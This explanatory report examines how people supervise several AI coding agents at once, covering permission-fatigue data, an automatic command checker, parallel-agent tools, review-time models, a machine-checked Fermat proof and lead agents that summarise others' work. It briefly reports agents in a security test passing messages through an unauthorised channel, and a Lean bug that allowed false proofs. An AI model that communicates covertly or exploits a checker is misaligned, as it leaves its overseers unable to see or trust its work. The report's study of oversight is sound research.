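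Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request was to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in the session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests. An automated command checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

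The testers refused only six commands that the program would have allowed. If the testers and the program had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The human check would also have taken a lot of time. If five agents each ask for permission once a minute and the user needs ten seconds to answer each request, the user is busy for 50 seconds of every minute.

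Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, although that does not easily explain why they did worse as a session went on. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that confirmation fatigue is real, but he pointed out that the program still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

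Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users had rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented, a much higher share than for single actions. A person with several agents can therefore probably do more good by reading a few plans than by approving hundreds of commands.

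### Running several agents at once

Long and colleagues first interviewed 14 experienced developers from their own organisation, Microsoft, who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Most typically ran two to four agents, and eight of the 14 typically ran three. The most anyone had run in an ordinary session was eight, although one developer had also given small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. The developers usually started another agent because they were waiting for the first.

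They had trouble keeping track of their agents. Some forgot what they had told an agent to do, and some discovered that an agent had been waiting for them to answer a question they had not seen. Unnoticed problems like these caused most of the waiting in the MAUVE drone experiment.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a program that runs alongside ordinary coding agents. It proposes which tasks can run at the same time and which must wait for others, keeps a summary of each agent's work, and shows on one screen which agents are running, have finished or need an answer.

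Sixteen developers tried ParallelPilot, most of them with limited experience of running agents in parallel. Each worked on two small applications, one for dating and one for shopping, using ParallelPilot for only one of them. Each application came with six tickets, or written requests for a change, and a 20-minute limit. Two tickets required changes to the same file, and another depended on the result of an earlier one.

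| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

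Developers completed tickets 63 per cent faster with ParallelPilot and ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. The small differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The display showed developers when an agent needed attention, but not how to judge or correct its work. Some felt that they knew the code less well with ParallelPilot. Without it, they had refreshed their memory of the code each time they worked out what an agent was doing. One described the change as "giving up my internal representation".

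The gain in speed would probably be smaller in ordinary work, because the experiment did not require anyone to review the code or merge the changes. Completing a ticket took about 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 minutes with it. If reading each result took another five minutes, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain would shrink from 63 to about 20 per cent. However, 14 of the 16 participants finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot, so some might have completed more if given more.

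### Which assumptions of the vehicle models carry over

The models for vehicles treat waiting as a loss, because a drone that circles while its operator is busy burns fuel and may drift into danger. A coding agent can wait overnight for an answer without losing its files, so in most programming a developer can leave agents waiting longer than any drone operator could. The delay still matters if another task depends on the result, or if somebody has meanwhile changed the same part of the program. It matters much more if the agent is trading shares or defending a network.

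The larger difference is that a longer run by a coding agent usually produces more for the operator to review. A submersible needs about the same amount of attention whether it has run for nine minutes or 90, provided the operator has not lost track of it.

Suppose an instruction takes five minutes, and reading the result takes a third as long as the agent spent producing it. For an agent that works for an hour, the original formula gives

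Fan-out = 60 / (5 + 20) + 1 = 3.4

The next table compares this with an agent whose work takes half as long to review and one whose work needs no reading.

| Length of each run | No reading | Reading takes a sixth of the run | Reading takes a third of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 4 hours | 49 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

Longer runs hardly increase fan-out when the developer has to read the results. Fan-out stays below 7 if reading takes a sixth as long as the run, and below 4 if it takes a third as long, no matter how long the agent can work alone. In this example, halving the reading time increases fan-out more than making an agent able to work eight times as long.

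The proportions are invented, but reading may take even longer in practice. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. An agent writing continuously at that speed would produce more than one person could read, but agents also spend time searching, testing and rewriting, so the finished code grows more slowly. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) similarly argues that verification has replaced capability as the bottleneck in software where errors have serious consequences.

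Neglect time is also harder to define. A vehicle's operator can often see when neglect time ends, but a coding agent that misunderstands its task in the fifth minute may work for another 55 and report success. In that case, the time until it stops does not show how long it could safely run alone. A developer can limit the wasted work by dividing the hour into four parts and checking each for two minutes. This adds eight minutes of work for the developer, but a mistake that the check catches wastes at most 15 minutes of the agent's time.

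The simple models also assume that one agent's problems arise independently of another's. But coding agents often work on the same program, where one can overwrite another's changes or build on its mistake. One developer whom Long and colleagues interviewed found that sorting out overlapping work could take longer than doing the tasks one after another. Many developers therefore gave each agent a separate copy of the program or tasks involving different files.

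Separation is less reliable when agents can find their own ways to communicate. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in a security test had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. An operator who judges each agent only by its own instructions could misjudge what the group will do.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that a company can control every agent in its own system, but not those of its suppliers and customers. If a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, the person in charge of purchasing can stop only the purchasing agent.

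### Results that a machine can check

An operator can supervise far more agents if a machine can check their work. In mathematics, the program Lean checks proofs written in its own precise language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians had accepted a proof since the 1990s, but nobody had finished translating one into a form a computer could check.

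The project began when Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, set out to test how far Claude could get. Dozens of agents took part, and according to Anthropic they worked largely on their own for 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems and writing 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's technical report describes a small human team that occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. People wrote only one line of mathematics, the statement of the theorem.

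The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform Peng built with colleagues. DAPLab (2026), Peng's laboratory at Columbia University, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could prove one statement while others worked elsewhere in the tree. Once Lean had accepted a proof, any agent could use the result without reading the proof.

This arrangement removes two of the difficulties with ordinary code. An agent cannot pass a false result to the others, because Lean will not accept it. A correct but irrelevant result would have wasted effort without weakening the final proof. Nobody has to read the intermediate work to know that the conclusion is true. Reading all 13 million lines at 40 lines a minute would take one person more than two and a half years of full-time work.

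A person still has to check that the statement means what it should, because Lean can confirm a correct proof of the wrong statement. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, but it would be harder for a theorem about objects the agents had defined themselves.

The check also relies on Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean give two different answers to the same small calculation, a contradiction from which one could "prove" anything. Lean's developers merged the first fix in about three hours and the last within five days. The bug is no reason to doubt Anthropic's proof, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. But because such bugs can occur, a team that relies on one checker for thousands of results should spend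 some of the time it saves on examining the checker.

Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same translation. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a lot about what computers can now formalise. The project is also an extreme case for supervision, because the goal could be stated in one line, whether the agents had reached it didn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a wrong attempt wasted only computing time.

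The web shop's spreadsheet lies in between. Tests can confirm that it contains the right orders, but not that customers will find it useful. Developers in the study by Park and colleagues also complained about code that worked but was repetitive or needlessly complicated, which makes later changes harder. Somebody has to read the code to notice these flaws.

Reid and colleagues regard software as an exception, because a program can check much of the output and errors appear quickly. Legal work and much research need the judgment of a qualified person. If an agent writes a report on the causes of a housing shortage, a program can confirm that every source exists, but a person may have to read the sources to see whether they support the conclusions. Ten agents that each write such a report in an hour could keep one careful reader busy for days.

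### Agents that direct other agents

Designers can spare the operator some of this work by putting another agent between the operator and the others. Since February 2026, Claude Code has let a lead agent divide a job among several others that work in parallel, as *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes. For the web shop, one agent might change the database, another the page and a third the tests. The developer gives the lead agent one instruction and receives one report.

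The lead agent adds a layer to the hierarchy. It does more than the operator's computer in Sheridan's diagram, because it also divides the work, judges the results and sends some of them back. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) argues that because a lead agent has a broader view of the job, it can notice systematic errors that the agent doing the work would miss.

Developers already use agents for much of the checking. Some developers on Reddit had separate agents look for security problems, missing tests and unnecessary complexity. Others used one company's agent to write code and another company's agent to review it, since two copies of one model may have the same blind spots. One developer's program passed messages between two agents but paused the exchange and alerted the developer if anything unusual happened. These reports describe how people work, but Park and colleagues did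 not measure how many errors they catch.

The lead agent's summary leaves things out, as any summary must. OrchVis, the system in which one agent coordinates the planning of a trip, at first shows the user only the main goals, such as the flight and the hotel, and hides which agent is doing what. It also calculates a score for each goal:

Score = share of requirements met + λ × share of preferences met

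Here λ sets the weight of the preferences. Suppose it is 0.5, and the user wants to fly to a city in time for an evening show. One plan meets every preference but only three of the four requirements, because the flight lands after the show starts. It scores 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. Another plan meets all four requirements but none of the preferences, and scores 1. A user who saw only the scores would choose the late flight. Zhou avoids this by also reporting whether the goal has been achieved.

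A misunderstanding at the start is harder to detect. OrchVis turns the user's request into goals and into tests for whether the agents have met them. If it interprets "Friday" as the Friday of the wrong week, the agents may book the wrong flight and pass every test, and the summary will then show a completed trip. Zhou's design lets the user prevent this by reading the goals before work begins.

Reports can also lose information at each layer. If each working agent mentions 90 per cent of the problems it finds, and the lead agent passes on 90 per cent of those, the person hears about 81 per cent. The person does not hear about problems that no agent has recognised.

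The person can look for errors that every agent has missed by reviewing a random sample of the finished work. Suppose five of 100 completed tasks contain a serious one. A developer who reviews ten tasks has a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five, and a developer who reviews 30 has an 84 per cent chance. Each still has to recognise the error, and 30 reviews at 20 minutes each take ten hours.
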